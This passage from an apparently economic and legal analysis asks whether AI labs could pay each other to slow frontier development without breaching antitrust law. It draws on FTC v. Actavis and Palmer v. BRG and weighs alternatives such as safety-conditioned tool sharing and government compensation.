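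The payment makes the deal acceptable but doesn't make B keep it. B could race secretly and collect the payment until A found out, gaining 15 a quarter. To deter that, $d^L$ would have to be at least 0.91.

The legal problem may be worse. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered a settlement between Solvay, which made a testosterone gel, and Actavis, which planned to sell a generic version. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until 2015, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for promoting Solvay's gel to doctors, but the Federal Trade Commission said Solvay was paying its competitor to wait. The Court declined to presume such deals illegal but held that a large, unexplained payment could violate antitrust law, and told lower courts to apply the rule of reason.

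Labs would have a weaker defence than Solvay, whose patent, if valid, let it keep competitors out for a time. A lab usually has no right to keep another lab's model off the market, so a payment for delay would look more like an ordinary agreement not to compete, which courts tend to condemn per se. In the example, mutual pacing with a payment gains the labs only 3 a quarter between them. If the payment adds more than 1.5 a quarter to each lab's expected legal cost, it wipes out that gain and the deal fails.

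Replacing cash with something else doesn't automatically avoid antitrust liability. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one provider of bar exam courses gave another an exclusive licence to its materials in Georgia, and the two agreed to stay out of each other's territory. The price of a course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. After *Actavis*, a federal appeals court ruled that a drug maker's promise not to launch its own generic could count as a payment to a competitor.

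An exchange is easier to defend if each side gets something worth roughly what it gives. Labs could swap security warnings, test results or time on each other's evaluation systems. But an even swap doesn't compensate B for the larger sacrifice it makes by pacing. Suppose sharing a testing tool lowers A's payoff by 1 a quarter and raises B's by 5. If A shares the tool only while B paces, mutual pacing is worth 9 to A and 6 to B, and both accept. That condition gives B a reason to pace, but it also lets a plaintiff call the tool a payment for delay. Sharing the tool unconditionally carries much less legal risk, but B can then take it and get 9 by racing.

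Labs might reduce the risk by attaching the condition to safety work instead of output. They could offer the tool to any developer, inside or outside the pact, that completes an agreed set of tests before release. B could then train as fast as it liked, but to get the tool it would have to finish the tests before release. The offer would compensate B for some of the delay and give the labs a better argument under the rule of reason, although it could slow B only as much as the tests required.

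So the prediction that payments can make any jointly beneficial deal acceptable is misleading for a pact among competitors. It is more reliable if a government pays. Congress could compensate B for pacing without money passing between rivals, and in the example B would accept anything above 3 a quarter. The programme would need strict limits on who could claim, since a company might otherwise start a frontier project just to be paid to slow it down.
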